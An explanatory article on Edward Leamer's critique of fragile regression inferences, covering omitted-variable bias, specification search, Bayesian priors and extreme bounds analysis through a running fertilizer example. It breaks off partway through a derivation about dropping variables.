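# Leamer's Fragility Critique and Sensitivity Analysis in Econometrics and Machine Learning

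## What does a regression estimate depend on?

Econometrics is the use of statistics to measure economic relationships, such as the effect of schooling on wages or of interest rates on investment. Most of its evidence comes from records of what people, firms and governments did, and little comes from experiments. Analysts have to make assumptions to get an estimate from such records, and two competent analysts can make different ones. Sensitivity analysis is any procedure that shows how a conclusion changes as the assumptions change. Edward Leamer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known case for it in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the text of a 1982 lecture in Toronto. He argued that nobody should believe an inference that minor changes in assumptions can reverse.

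The assumptions he had in mind mostly concern regression, the workhorse of the field.

### Coefficients and their errors

Suppose a farmer records the yield and the amount of fertilizer used on each of many plots. If each plot is a point on a graph of yield against fertilizer, a regression finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope of this line, called the regression coefficient, is the average difference in yield between plots whose fertilizer amounts differ by one unit. If a regression has several explanatory variables, each coefficient is the average difference in yield associated with one more unit of that variable when the others stay the same. A control variable is one that the analyst includes to hold it constant rather than to study its effect.

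Another set of plots would give a somewhat different slope. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. It shrinks slowly as the sample grows, so halving it takes four times as many plots. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives the t-statistic, so a coefficient of 2 with a standard error of 0.8 has a t-statistic of 2.5. If fertilizer had no effect, about 5 percent of samples would still give a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 by chance. Economists call a result outside that range "significant at the 5 percent level".

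The F-statistic serves the same purpose for several coefficients together. The analyst fits the equation with and without a group of variables. The F-statistic is the loss of fit per dropped variable, divided by the residual variance of the full equation. If the dropped variables have no effect, it is typically around 1. With two such variables and 100 observations, it exceeds 3.09 by chance only 5 percent of the time.

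Each of these numbers depends on a specification, the full set of choices that define a statistical model: the variables, the functional form (the shape of the equation), the sample, and the assumptions about the errors. Researchers usually calculate the standard error as if the specification were correct, so it measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling.

The choice of functional form alone can determine the practical conclusion drawn from a regression. Leamer imagines a farmer who has used one dose of fertilizer on some plots and none on others, and wants to know the most profitable dose. If yield is linear in fertilizer, so is profit, and the best dose is either zero or unlimited, depending on the price. A curve that eventually bends down gives a more sensible answer, but infinitely many such curves fit the data from two doses equally well, and they imply different best doses.

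### What happens when light is left out

The choice of variables causes most of the trouble. Leamer's model of the farm has yield depending on fertilizer and on light:

yield = α + β × fertilizer + γ × light + error

Here β is the effect the farmer wants to know, γ is the effect of light, and the error collects everything else, which in this example has no connection with fertilizer. Light is expensive to measure, so the farmer leaves it out. Suppose, though, that he has been spreading more fertilizer on his sunnier plots. Light is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and on average

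light = r₀ + r₁ × fertilizer

Putting the second equation into the first gives

yield = (α + γr₀) + (β + γr₁) × fertilizer + error

A regression of yield on fertilizer alone estimates β + γr₁, where β is the true effect of fertilizer, γ is the effect of light, and r₁ is the amount by which light rises with each unit of fertilizer. The extra term, γr₁, is the omitted-variable bias. If β is 2, γ is 3 and r₁ is 0.5, the regression gives 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5.

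The estimate of 3.5 accurately describes these plots. Plots with one more unit of fertilizer do yield 3.5 more, so someone who only wanted to predict a plot's yield from its fertilizer could use it. But a farmer who adds a unit of fertilizer to a plot without changing its light will gain only 2. With data from a million plots, the standard error would be tiny, but the estimate would still be 3.5.

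The bias can also be downward. If a farmer gives shaded plots extra fertilizer to make up for the shade, light might fall by one unit for each extra unit of fertilizer. The same regression would then give 2 − 3 = −1, and fertilizer would appear to harm crops. Something similar seems to have happened in research on class size. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, note that studies often found that children in smaller classes did worse on tests, even with controls for demographic variables. Schools often put struggling children in small classes, which probably explains at least part of the finding.

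The remedy is to measure light and include it in the regression. In effect, the regression then removes the part of fertilizer that is predictable from light and relates yield to the rest. If fertilizer and light have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error on fertilizer is about 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation, other things equal. If they move together perfectly, nothing remains after light is removed, and fertilizer's effect can't be estimated.

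Adding some controls can spoil the comparison. Angrist and Pischke give the example of studies that estimated the effect of class size while holding total spending per pupil constant. Smaller classes need more teachers, who cost money, so a school that shrinks its classes on a fixed budget has to cut something else. The coefficient then combines the effect of smaller classes with the effect of those cuts. The data do not determine whether a variable belongs in the equation, which depends on how the analyst thinks the world works.

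### Specification search

Textbook theory assumes that the analyst knows the specification before seeing the data. Leamer was a graduate student at the University of Michigan from 1967 to 1970, and in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?* he recalls watching the economics faculty build a model of the American economy in the basement and then teach, on the top floor, a theory of inference that had little to do with that work. He called the basement work specification search, which means fitting many specifications and reporting the one or few that the researcher prefers. By 1983 he put the number of models fitted for a published result at "many, perhaps thousands". Leamer later said that standard errors and t-statistics "lose their meaning well before you get to your ...".

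A test at the 5 percent level has a one in twenty chance of a false positive when there is no effect. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. With fifty tests, the chance is 92 percent and the average number of false positives is 2.5. If the researcher then publishes only the significant result and reports a 5 percent level, that figure is the false positive rate for a single test and understates the rate for the whole search.

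A University of Wisconsin teaching page, *Example: Data-Snooping in Stepwise Regression* (2015), uses simulated data to show how searching for variables can make noise look significant. The data are 100 observations of an outcome and fifty explanatory variables, all pure noise. Stepwise regression, an automatic routine that adds and drops variables according to their statistics, selects two variables whose F-statistic exceeds 3.09, the 5% critical value. But that critical value is correct only for two variables chosen in advance, and the routine searched for a good pair among the 1,225 that fifty variables can form.

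The statistician David Freedman had used noise of the same dimensions in 1983, and the appearance of strong relationships among unrelated variables after such screening is now called Freedman's paradox. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) repeated the exercise on a smaller scale, with twenty candidate variables and forty observations. Because each variable can be included or excluded, this still required fitting 1,048,576 models to each dataset.

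In practice, researchers usually have reasons for the variables they try. Leamer describes a man who expects a positive coefficient, gets a negative one, and looks for another variable to include until the sign turns positive. The added variable may well belong in the equation. But he would not have looked for it if the first estimate had been positive, so the final estimate is weaker evidence for his view than its t-statistic implies.

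It is hard to work out how much data mining weakens the evidence for a result. Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, compares the practice to firing at a blank wall and then drawing the bull's eye around the bullet hole. A researcher can report the unsuccessful models too, or demand a stricter significance level, and so get roughly the right error rate. Spanos thinks this is necessary but insufficient, because the correction assumes that each model tried was adequate, with errors that behave as the formulas require. He also argues that the same data that suggested a problem with a model's assumptions can be used to test them, provided that the test would probably have found no fault if none existed. A VoxEU column goes further and argues that data mining is productive when done properly. The objection is to searching for a preferred answer and then reporting it as if there had been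 no search.

Few researchers in the period reported the models they had tried and discarded. Spanos quotes Johnston and DiNardo's textbook, which says this was because data mining was disreputable and because nobody could calculate the correct significance levels after a search. Leamer doubts that disclosure alone would have solved the problem, since a reader who learns of ninety discarded models still needs some way to discount the one that was kept.

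Leamer approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which he had picked up in Michigan's mathematics department. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what he believes about a quantity before he sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes what he should believe afterwards. Suppose the farmer's prior for the effect of fertilizer is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the regression gives an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1. The two are equally precise, so the posterior is centred halfway between them, at 1. If the standard error were 0.1, the posterior would be centred on 1.98 and the prior would hardly matter. Leamer suggests treating the prior as a summary of an earlier, hypothetical dataset. Priors also offer a way to think about control variables. A researcher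 who leaves light out of the regression is acting as if he were certain it has no effect, and one who includes it in the ordinary way is acting as if he had no idea how large its effect might be. Most people's opinions lie somewhere between the two.

### Econometrics around 1980

By 1980 searching for a regression specification took much less effort, because computers had replaced desk calculators and stepwise programs had partly automated the work. The economist Michael Lovell, whom Spanos quotes, remarked in 1983 that it was by no means obvious that knowledge of the economy had grown in proportion. The supply of data had not. According to Leamer, the data banks of the National Bureau of Economic Research held 2,000 macroeconomic series but fewer than thirty annual observations. Economists had a few experiments, such as a trial of income maintenance in Seattle and Denver, but mostly had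 to rely on historical data.

By 1977, economists knew that something was wrong with their methods. In their introduction to the proceedings of a conference on method held at Ann Arbor that June, Ramsey and Kmenta complained of small samples that could be repeated only at great cost, and of procedures whose results were sensitive to detailed specifications that economists didn't know enough to supply. The same year, Anita Summers and Barbara Wolfe published a study of school resources and achievement that reported only the final result of a long specification search. They described their search algorithm and warned readers that "the data have been mined, of course". Angrist and Pischke count the study among the better ones of its time.

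In "Econometrics: Alchemy or Science?" (1980), the British econometrician David Hendry showed that cumulative rainfall in the United Kingdom explained inflation better than the money stock did. Cumulative rainfall can only go up, and prices had been going up too. When two series drift like this, each year's value lies close to the last, so thirty years of data contain much less than thirty separate pieces of information. The ordinary formulas treat each year as a separate piece, so they can produce large t-statistics even when the series are unrelated. The statistician Udny Yule had shown this in 1926 with simulations he worked by hand. In *Cointegration Analysis* (2008), Hendry explained that he had meant to show that econometricians understood the problem well enough to create it at will, which meant they could also learn to detect it.

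In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Christopher Sims (1980) attacked the claim that the large models used by governments and central banks were identified. A model is identified when different values of its coefficients would produce visibly different data. Supply and demand are the classic difficulty, because economists see only the prices and quantities traded, which depend on both. To separate the two, economists usually assume that some variable shifts one but not the other. For example, a frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee and doesn't change how much coffee Americans like to drink. But Americans who read about the frost may stockpile coffee before the price rises, in which case the frost also shifts demand.

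Sims called identification of this kind "incredible" and thought it was widespread in the big models. The FRB-MIT model treated over 90 variables as determined outside the economy it described, and he thought many of them were treated this way by default, without good reason. Some would have taken too much work to explain. Others were policy variables, such as federal spending, even though policy itself responds to the economy. He thought the models still had some use, since they forecast tolerably well, and false restrictions can even reduce forecast errors in a model with many coefficients. But the same restrictions could make a model unfit for formal tests of one economic theory against another.

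Hendry favoured starting from a general model that contained all the candidate variables and testing which could be dropped. Sims proposed dropping the doubtful restrictions and letting every variable in a small system depend on the past values of all the others. Christiano (2012) describes this method under its later name, vector autoregression. Leamer, who cited both men as fellow critics in 1983, proposed leaving the choice of specification open and reporting how much the results depended on it.

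## Why did Leamer say that a fragile inference should not be believed?

Leamer had been working towards this proposal for about ten years. In his 1978 book, *Specification Searches*, he classified economists' searches into six kinds and worked out how each kind affected their conclusions. He did not want to ban them, because he thought that a researcher with judgment and a purpose could find something true by searching a dataset. His 1983 article presented the same concerns in a form that any economist could follow.

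Leamer was born in 1944, studied mathematics at Princeton, and earned a doctorate in economics at Michigan in 1970. He taught at Harvard, moved to UCLA in 1975, and from 2000 also directed the university's business forecast. He died on 25 February 2025 after a brief illness with ALS, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Edward E. Leamer ’66*. *Edward Leamer Deserves a Nobel Prize for Improving Argumentation That Uses Statistics* (Kling, 2020) credits him with launching the movement to examine statistical inference critically.

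### Uncertainty that more data cannot reduce

The argument begins with the farmer who regresses yield on fertilizer and leaves out light. His slope can miss the true effect because of the luck of the sample, and also because of omitted-variable bias:

slope = true effect + bias + sampling error

Usually he does not know how large the bias is, or even its sign. Using a method he had published in 1974, Leamer treats the bias as a random quantity with an average of zero and a variance of M. If it has no connection with the sampling error, the variances add up:

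variance of the slope around the true effect = S + M

S is sampling uncertainty, the square of the usual standard error. M is misspecification uncertainty, which comes from wrong assumptions. The farmer leaves his estimate where it was and widens the margin of error around it. If he had reason to think the bias was positive, he would have to lower the estimate as well.

S shrinks as the farmer adds plots, but M stays the same. To illustrate this, Leamer imagines asking a roomful of volunteers to measure a coin with rulers. Their average is 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. He could halve the standard error by recruiting three more rooms of volunteers, but he calls this a silly way to improve the measurement because the rulers are too crude.

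If all the rulers share a flaw, and the resulting bias has a standard deviation of 0.02 millimetres, the total uncertainty is the square root of 0.013² + 0.02², or about 0.024 millimetres. Four rooms of volunteers reduce it only to about 0.021, and no number of rooms will bring it below 0.02. With perfect rulers, about 42 percent of the people in the first room could reach 0.02. Past a certain point, a more accurate instrument, such as a micrometer, helps more than additional volunteers.

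The farmer can't work out M from his records. In the example above, his regression gave a slope of 3.5 because the true effect was 2 and the bias was 1.5. A true effect of 3.5 with no bias would have produced the same yields on the same plots, so he can't tell which is right from fertilizer and yield records, however many he has. He could measure light, but then he would face the same question about rainfall. Leamer concludes that the analyst has to use other grounds to decide how good the data are.

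Leamer (1989) argued in *Planning, Criticism, and Revision* that researchers who test a model for faults and find none should still enlarge their standard errors, because anyone who tests a model is not certain that it is right.

Leamer thought that medical researchers had reached the limit set by M in their work on diet and heart disease. The Japanese ate less cholesterol than Americans and had less heart disease, but they also differed from Americans in many other ways. Pigs on a high-cholesterol diet developed blocked arteries, but results in pigs may not hold for people. Studying more Japanese or more pigs would have reduced S but not M, so he thought it was time to pay for a randomized experiment.

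### How different are experiments?

In a randomized experiment, chance decides which plots get fertilizer, so fertilizer has no systematic connection with light or anything else. Leamer accepts that this makes M much smaller, but denies that it makes experiments a different kind of evidence.

Leamer points out that a random draw can turn out badly. Suppose five of ten plots lie under trees, and a farmer picks five plots at random to fertilize. The chance that he picks exactly the five under the trees is 1 in 252, and Leamer says that if this happens, the experiment is the same as if the farmer had chosen those plots on purpose. Many econometricians would reply that the method is unbiased, so other experiments would err in the opposite direction. Leamer compares them to a lawyer who says that "on the average justice was done" because he lost cases he should have won when he was young and won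 cases he should have lost when he was older.

This is a fair warning about small experiments, but it concerns S rather than M. If twenty of forty plots are under trees, the chance of picking exactly those twenty is about one in 138 billion. Milder imbalances also tend to shrink as the number of plots grows.

For M to be above zero, an experiment needs a flaw that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Leamer imagines a technician who takes his calculator into the field to generate random numbers, and fertilizes the plots that draw small ones. The calculator produces large numbers when it heats up in the sun and small numbers when it stays cool in the shade, so the shaded plots get the fertilizer. Leamer admits that the story is fanciful, but says that anyone who thinks it possible has to set M above zero. For anyone who thinks it impossible, he has other examples, such as mismeasured fertilizer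 or human error in carrying out the instructions. So experiments differ from other data "in degree, but not in kind".

The difference in degree can still be very large. Leamer grants that M is often small enough in an experiment for the analyst to treat it as zero, and that this is very rarely true of other data. His argument therefore does little to reassure an economist who uses historical records. It mainly shows that the economist and the experimenter both rely on a judgment about M, and that the experimenter's judgment is usually much easier to defend.

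### Assumptions that change with breakfast

Analysts must also rely on opinion to choose the shape of a curve. When the farmer looked for the most profitable dose of fertilizer, he found that infinitely many curves fit data from two doses. A third dose gives him a single quadratic curve, which might have a peak. But if he allows a cubic curve, infinitely many fit again, with peaks in different places. Leamer says the same can happen with a polynomial of any degree, and concludes that nobody really believes a model with a finite number of parameters. People draw a sensible curve through a scatter of points because they already expect yields to change smoothly and to have one peak.

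In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer advised economists to give up the goal of objective inference. He defined a fact as an opinion held by everyone, or at least by everyone whose opinion one cares about. He felt comfortable assuming normally distributed errors but uncomfortable using a prior, and he suspected this was mostly because other econometricians routinely assumed normal errors and hardly ever used priors.

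These opinions troubled Leamer because they were whimsical. He might treat the errors as correlated in one analysis and uncorrelated in the next, or include data from the 1950s and then leave them out. "Does it depend on what I had for breakfast?" he asked. Economists can control the whimsy by agreeing on a convention, but the convention may not suit the problem. Ridge regression, for example, in effect uses a standard prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero, and Leamer thought this prior was rarely sensible.

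Leamer's solution was to make broader assumptions. A farmer would find it hard to explain why his prior has a standard deviation of exactly 1 rather than 0.9, but he could more easily defend a range from 0.5 to 2. Leamer's own examples of assumptions that need not be whimsical are a symmetric error distribution with one peak and a prior centred on zero.

### The mapping from assumptions to conclusions

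With broad assumptions, the analyst usually gets a range of conclusions. For example, the farmer's regression gave an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1, and his prior was centred on 0. The table shows the centre of his posterior under different sets of priors.

| Centre of the prior | Standard deviation of the prior | Standard error of the regression | Centre of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
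| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 | −0.4 to 1.8 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.1 | 1.88 to 2.00 |

If everyone agrees the prior should be centred on 0, the farmer can say fertilizer probably helps, but not by how much. If some of his neighbours would centre it as low as −1, he can't even be sure of the sign. Much better data would settle the argument, as in the last row.

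More data of the same kind would not settle a disagreement about bias. If reasonable people think that the bias in a slope of 3.5 could be anything from −0.5 to 2, the true effect could be anything from 1.5 to 4, whether the slope was estimated from a hundred plots or a million.

Leamer called this relationship the mapping from assumptions to inferences, and he thought a researcher's job was to report it. His slogan was "The mapping is the message." If every assumption in a set leads to essentially the same conclusion, the conclusion is robust, or "sturdy", as in the title of Leamer's collected essays, *Sturdy Econometrics* (1994), and the researcher says so. If some of the assumptions lead to radically different conclusions, the researcher either suspends judgment or works harder to justify a narrower set of assumptions.

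Many economists already published tables showing how an estimate changed when they added or dropped a few variables. Leamer approved of the idea but thought the tables covered too few specifications. A table with six columns shows six of infinitely many possible specifications, and readers can't tell whether the author picked six that happened to agree.

Leamer claimed that "an inference is not believable if it is fragile". He reasoned that if a researcher could just as reasonably have made a slightly different assumption that led to the opposite conclusion, he has no good reason to believe his own. Leamer thought that readers already behaved as if they knew this, because they waited until researchers with opposite opinions had attacked a result before they believed it. He argued that it would be more efficient for the original researcher to attack the result himself.

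### Where the list of assumptions ends

Nobody can report the whole mapping, because the list of possible assumptions never ends. Leamer calls the limit of the assumptions that an analysis considers its "horizon." Convention allows a narrow horizon in an experiment. If the farmer assigned fertilizer at random, he can relate yields to fertilizer alone, with little risk that someone will object that he forgot about light. Without random assignment, he has to include light, and then someone will ask about rainfall, temperature and soil depth.

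Leamer thought that a researcher could make the list of alternative assumptions long enough that it no longer mattered exactly where it ended, but this is hard to check. A longer list can widen the range of conclusions but never narrow it, because it still includes all the earlier assumptions. A robust conclusion may therefore become fragile when someone thinks of another variable. A macroeconomist with fewer than thirty annual observations also has far too little data to include every candidate variable.

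Standard statistical tests do not solve the problem. The Durbin-Watson test, for example, checks for a correlation between each error and the one before it, so whoever runs it has already thought of that possibility. Other tests check only whether the model fits, without comparing it to a specific alternative. Since no model is exactly right, these tests will reject any model if the sample is large enough, and Leamer dismissed them as "elaborate rituals for measuring the effective sample size".

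### Sherlock Holmes inference

Leamer knew of only one way to find out whether the horizon was too narrow, which was to study the observations that didn't fit. He called this Sherlock Holmes inference, after the detective's warning against theorizing before one has all the evidence. In statistical theory, by contrast, analysts are supposed to state their assumptions first and then process the data mechanically.

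Holmes's method risks double counting, because the researcher gets a hypothesis from the data and then uses the same data as evidence for it. To correct for this, Leamer holds the researcher to what he originally said about the bias. Suppose a farmer starts by saying that the bias in his slope has a standard deviation of 0.5. His regression gives a slope of 3.5, which seems too high, so he goes back and measures light. He finds that light rises by 0.5 for each unit of fertilizer. The bias is therefore 0.5 times the effect of light, so to be consistent with his earlier statement, he must use a prior for the effect of light that is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

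Suppose the new regression estimates the effect of light at 3, with a standard error of 1, and the effect of fertilizer at 2. Combining the estimate for light with the prior lowers it to 1.5. The estimate for fertilizer then becomes 3.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75, so it has fallen only half as far as it did in the regression. If the farmer had said at the start that the bias had a standard deviation of 2, his estimate would now be about 2.1, but he would also have had to admit that his first estimate was unreliable.

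Leamer admitted that this method needs "a discipline that is lacking even in its author". His easier advice was that a researcher should ask, before looking at the data, what he would do if his favourite coefficient had the wrong sign. If he would add a particular variable, he should include it from the beginning.

Some scholars think there is little to correct. Leamer discusses the statistician Bruce Hill, who followed Keynes in arguing that how strongly data support a model does not depend on when somebody thought of it. Hill thought it was still difficult to judge how plausible the model would have seemed without the data, but considered this difficulty mainly psychological. Heckman and Singer (2023), who also take Holmes as an example to follow, go further in *Abducting Economics* and defend constructing hypotheses from data as a legitimate and essential part of economics.

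By 1989 Leamer himself had narrowed the problem of double counting to cases where an economist gets an idea from the data that he could not have planned for. He noted that an economist who looks at a graph to decide whether to fit a straight line or a curve is usually following a plan, even if he has never written it down. In principle, someone could show him a series of invented graphs, record his choices and calculate how often he goes wrong. Leamer knew of no theory of when to look for unplanned ideas, and he warned readers to be suspicious of anyone who claimed to have automated the process.

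### Which changes are minor?

Leamer's principle depends heavily on what counts as a "minor" change in assumptions, but he gives no way to measure the distance between two assumptions. Dropping the 1930s from the sample might be trivial in a study of fertilizer but a serious mistake in a study of unemployment. He says researchers must either anticipate their readers' opinions or recommend their own, and should preferably do both. Whether a change is minor therefore depends on the audience. If all the readers share a mistaken assumption, nobody will ask whether the inference holds without it.

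The limits of a set of assumptions can also be as arbitrary as a single assumption. In the farmer's example, with a standard error of 1, the sign of the effect is in doubt only if the centre of the prior can fall below −0.5. A researcher who sets the lower limit at −0.4 will call the result robust, while one who sets it at −0.6 will call it fragile, and nothing in the data justifies either choice.

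Even so, a set of assumptions has an advantage over a single one. Readers can more easily believe that the right prior is centred somewhere between −0.4 and 0.4 than exactly on 0. They can also see whether their own opinion falls inside the set, and if it does, the conclusion applies to them.

In a 1985 reply to critics, Leamer said that the set of assumptions must be wide enough to be credible, and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. If the range is useful only when the set is too narrow to be credible, the inference is too fragile to believe. This standard makes it harder to cheat, because a researcher who narrows the set to get a clear answer also makes the set less credible. But readers still have to judge what is credible and what is useful. Leamer had made that judgment in 1983 about data on executions and murder, and decided that the data could not support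 a conclusion either way about whether executions deter murder.

A Bayesian might object that some assumptions in a credible set are more plausible than others, so a conclusion shouldn't be rejected just because it fails under assumptions that hardly anyone takes seriously. The Bayesian alternative is to give each assumption a probability and average over them. Leamer was sympathetic to Bayesian methods but thought that building a complete prior from scratch involved too many partly arbitrary decisions, which would bring the whimsy back. His approach avoids those decisions, but it ignores any differences in plausibility within the set.

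Sometimes suspending judgment is not an option. Leamer wrote that he would suspend both inference and decision when credible assumptions conflicted, but the farmer still has to decide how much fertilizer to use this year, and using none is also a decision. If the effect could be anything from −0.4 to 1.8, he will have to rely on his own opinion, but he at least knows that his neighbours could reasonably decide differently from the same data.

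## How does extreme bounds analysis find the range of possible estimates?

Extreme bounds analysis is Leamer's method for reporting how inferences depend on assumptions. It deals mainly with the choice of control variables in a linear regression. The analyst states which specifications he is willing to consider, then calculates the largest and smallest estimates they give for one coefficient. *Reporting the Fragility of Regression Estimates* (Leamer and Leonard, 1983) sets out the standard version.

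The analyst first chooses a focus coefficient, the effect whose size or sign is in question, and then divides the explanatory variables into two groups. Free variables appear in every specification because the analyst believes their coefficients are not zero. Doubtful variables are controls that the analyst is willing to drop or combine with others because he thinks their coefficients may well be zero. The focus coefficient usually belongs to a free variable, but it can also be a sum of several coefficients, such as the effects of this year's and last year's fertilizer.

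By the usual convention, the result is fragile if the range includes zero and robust otherwise. This depends only on the sign of the estimates, so a range from 0.01 to 10 counts as robust even though the difference between those values would matter to a farmer.

### Four regressions on one farm

Suppose a farmer measures two kinds of light, and a regression with everything in it gives

yield = 0.5 × fertilizer + 1 × morning sun − 1 × afternoon sun + error

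Morning sun helps the crop, but afternoon sun scorches it. The farmer scales each explanatory variable to a variance of 1. He has spread more fertilizer on sunny plots, so fertilizer has a correlation of 0.5 with each kind of sun. Morning and afternoon sun are uncorrelated. Fertilizer is the free variable, and its coefficient is the focus. The two kinds of sun are the doubtful variables.

With two doubtful variables, the farmer can run four regressions. The table also gives R², the share of the variance in yields that each regression explains, assuming the errors have a variance of 1.

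| Controls | Coefficient on fertilizer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.08 |
| Morning sun only | −0.167 | 0.49 |
| Afternoon sun only | 1.167 | 0.49 |

Without controls, morning sun contributes an omitted-variable bias of 0.5 × 1 and afternoon sun contributes 0.5 × (−1), so the two cancel. Controlling only for morning sun removes the first bias but leaves the second. Among plots with equal morning sun, the variance of fertilizer falls to 0.75, while its covariance with afternoon sun is still 0.5. Afternoon sun therefore rises by 0.5/0.75, or 0.667, with each unit of fertilizer, and the estimate is 0.5 − 0.667 = −0.167.

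The sign of the estimated effect depends on which kind of light the farmer controls for. Most researchers would start by comparing the regression with no controls to the regression with all of them, which would not reveal this because both give exactly the same estimate. From that comparison, the farmer might report that controlling for light makes no difference.

### Why combinations count as well as subsets

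Even the full list of four regressions depends on how the farmer recorded the sun. Suppose his neighbour uses the same data but records the total sun on each plot and the surplus of morning over afternoon sun. These two numbers contain the same information as separate morning and afternoon figures, so the regression with both of them fits equally well and gives the same 0.5 for fertilizer. But the neighbour still gets 0.5 if he drops the total, the surplus, or both, so he will call the effect robust even though the farmer calls it fragile.

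Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, gives this dependence on definitions as the reason Leamer and Leonard looked beyond subsets. They let the analyst control for any linear combination of the doubtful variables, which in this case means any index of the form

a × morning sun + b × afternoon sun

Setting b to zero controls for morning sun alone, and setting a equal to b controls for total sun. The neighbour's variables are combinations of the farmer's, and vice versa, so both men now search the same set of specifications and find the same range.

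The estimates range from −0.207 to 1.207. The lowest comes from an index that gives afternoon sun 0.17 times the weight of morning sun, and the highest comes from the index with those weights swapped. Few farmers would think of using either index, but the four ordinary regressions already gave a range nearly as wide.

The division into free and doubtful variables matters more. If the farmer is sure that afternoon sun affects yields and makes it a free variable, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.167, and the positive sign is robust. If he makes morning sun free instead, the same data give a range of −0.167 to 0.5, and the sign remains fragile.

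### The range from two regressions

There are infinitely many indexes, but nobody has to try them. The econometrician Trevor Breusch showed in 1990 that the bounds follow from ordinary output for two regressions, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none. As Ericsson reports it, the formula is

bounds = (b₁ + b₀)/2 ± ½ × √( [se₁² − (s₁²/s₀²) × se₀²] × q × F )

Here b₁ is the focus coefficient in the full regression, se₁ is its standard error and s₁² is the residual variance. The symbols b₀, se₀ and s₀² stand for the same quantities in the regression without the doubtful variables. There are q doubtful variables, and F is the F-statistic for dropping all of them.

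The formula has a geometric explanation in which each regression is a point and the squared distance between two points is the difference in their fit, measured by the sum of squared residuals. Replacing the full set of controls with a single index loses some fit, and dropping that index loses the rest. On the farm, regressions explain 2.25 units of variance with both controls, 1.58 with morning sun only and 0.25 with neither. The two losses, 0.67 and 1.33, add up to the total loss of 2, so by Pythagoras's theorem the three points form a right-angled triangle whose longest side joins the full regression to the one with no controls.

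All points that make a right angle with the two ends of a line lie on a circle with that line as its diameter. Every index therefore gives a point on the same circle, or on a sphere when there are more than two doubtful variables. Its centre is halfway between the two regressions, which explains the first term of the formula. Its diameter depends on the fit lost by dropping all the doubtful variables, which is why the formula includes F. The expression in square brackets converts distance in this picture into units of the focus coefficient.

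For a farm with n plots, the calculation goes as follows:

- Half the variance of fertilizer remains after removing both kinds of sun, so se₁² is 2s₁²/n.
- The regression without controls uses all the variance of fertilizer, so (s₁²/s₀²) × se₀² is s₁²/n.
- The bracket is therefore s₁²/n.
- Dropping both controls raises the sum of squared residuals by 2n, so q × F is 2n/s₁².

The product is 2, whatever the number of plots or the variance of the errors. Half its square root is 0.707, so the range is 0.5 ± 0.707. A million plots with the same correlations would give just as wide a range. Like Leamer's misspecification uncertainty, the range doesn't shrink as plots are added, although it covers only the doubtful variables that the farmer has measured.

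The range is narrow if the doubtful variables explain little, because F is then small. It is also narrow if the focus variable is only weakly correlated with them, because the bracketed term is then close to zero. A large randomized experiment usually meets the second condition. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* objects that the bounds only repackage a familiar statistic, because of the role F plays in the formula.

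Finding the exact range over subsets is harder, even though there are fewer of them, because no such formula exists. Thirty possible controls give more than a billion regressions. *Branch and Bound to Assess Stability of Regression Coefficients in Uncertain Models* (Knaeble, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that avoids running most of them. At each step, it calculates a limit on how far the coefficient could move if any of the remaining controls were added. If that limit lies inside the range already found, the algorithm skips all the regressions that add those controls. On a dataset with thirty controls, it examined 41,537 cases in 42 minutes on a laptop.

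They also applied it to vitamin D and body mass index, with 27 controls. The coefficient was −0.0496 with no controls, and it stayed between −0.0581 and −0.0440 across all 134 million subsets of the controls. They had thought the sign might plausibly change. The range does not account for controls that the survey did not measure, such as genes.

### Priors centred on zero

Extreme bounds also have a Bayesian meaning, which was how Leamer came to them. For several coefficients and a prior centred on zero, the formula for combining the prior with the data is

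posterior mean = (H + V⁻¹)⁻¹ H b

where b is the list of estimates from the full regression, H is a matrix that measures their precision, and V is the prior covariance matrix. V contains the prior variance of each coefficient and the prior covariances between them.

Every regression on a subset of the controls corresponds to an extreme choice of V. Cinelli (2015), in *Model Ambiguity in R*, points out that dropping a variable gives its coefficient a prior variance of zero, while including it gives the coefficient an infinite prior variance. A farmer who controls only for total sun is certain that the two kinds of sun have equal effects but has no idea how large those effects are, so his opinions about the two coefficients are perfectly correlated.

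Gary Chamberlain and Leamer worked out in 1976 where the posterior mean must lie when the analyst specifies only a class of priors. If the free coefficients have no informative prior and the doubtful ones have a prior centred on zero, with any covariance matrix, the posterior mean lies inside or on the circle in the geometric picture. The extreme bounds therefore cover moderate opinions as well as dogmatic ones, and the analyst has to commit only to the centre of the prior.

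The choice between subsets and combinations then depends on whether the farmer's opinions about the two coefficients are correlated. If they are independent, V is diagonal, and his posterior mean is a weighted average of the four subset regressions, so it cannot fall outside their range. But independent opinions about morning and afternoon sun generally imply correlated opinions about the total and the surplus, so if the farmer and his neighbour both assume independence, they disagree. Leamer (2015) argues in *S-values and Bayesian weighted all-subsets regressions* that data are never rich enough to estimate the whole matrix credibly. Anyone who doubts that V is diagonal therefore more or less has to do a sensitivity analysis.

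### When dropping a variable cannot change the sign

A reader who sees only the full regression can sometimes rule out a change of sign by looking at the t-statistics. In 1975 Leamer proved that dropping one variable cannot reverse the sign of another variable's coefficient if that coefficient's t-statistic is larger in absolute value than the dropped variable's.

Suppose that the full regression gives fertilizer a coefficient of b with a standard error of s_b, and gives the variable to be dropped a coefficient of c with a standard error of s_c. There may be other controls, which stay in throughout. By the omitted-variable formula, dropping the variable changes the fertilizer coefficient to

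b′ = b + c × d

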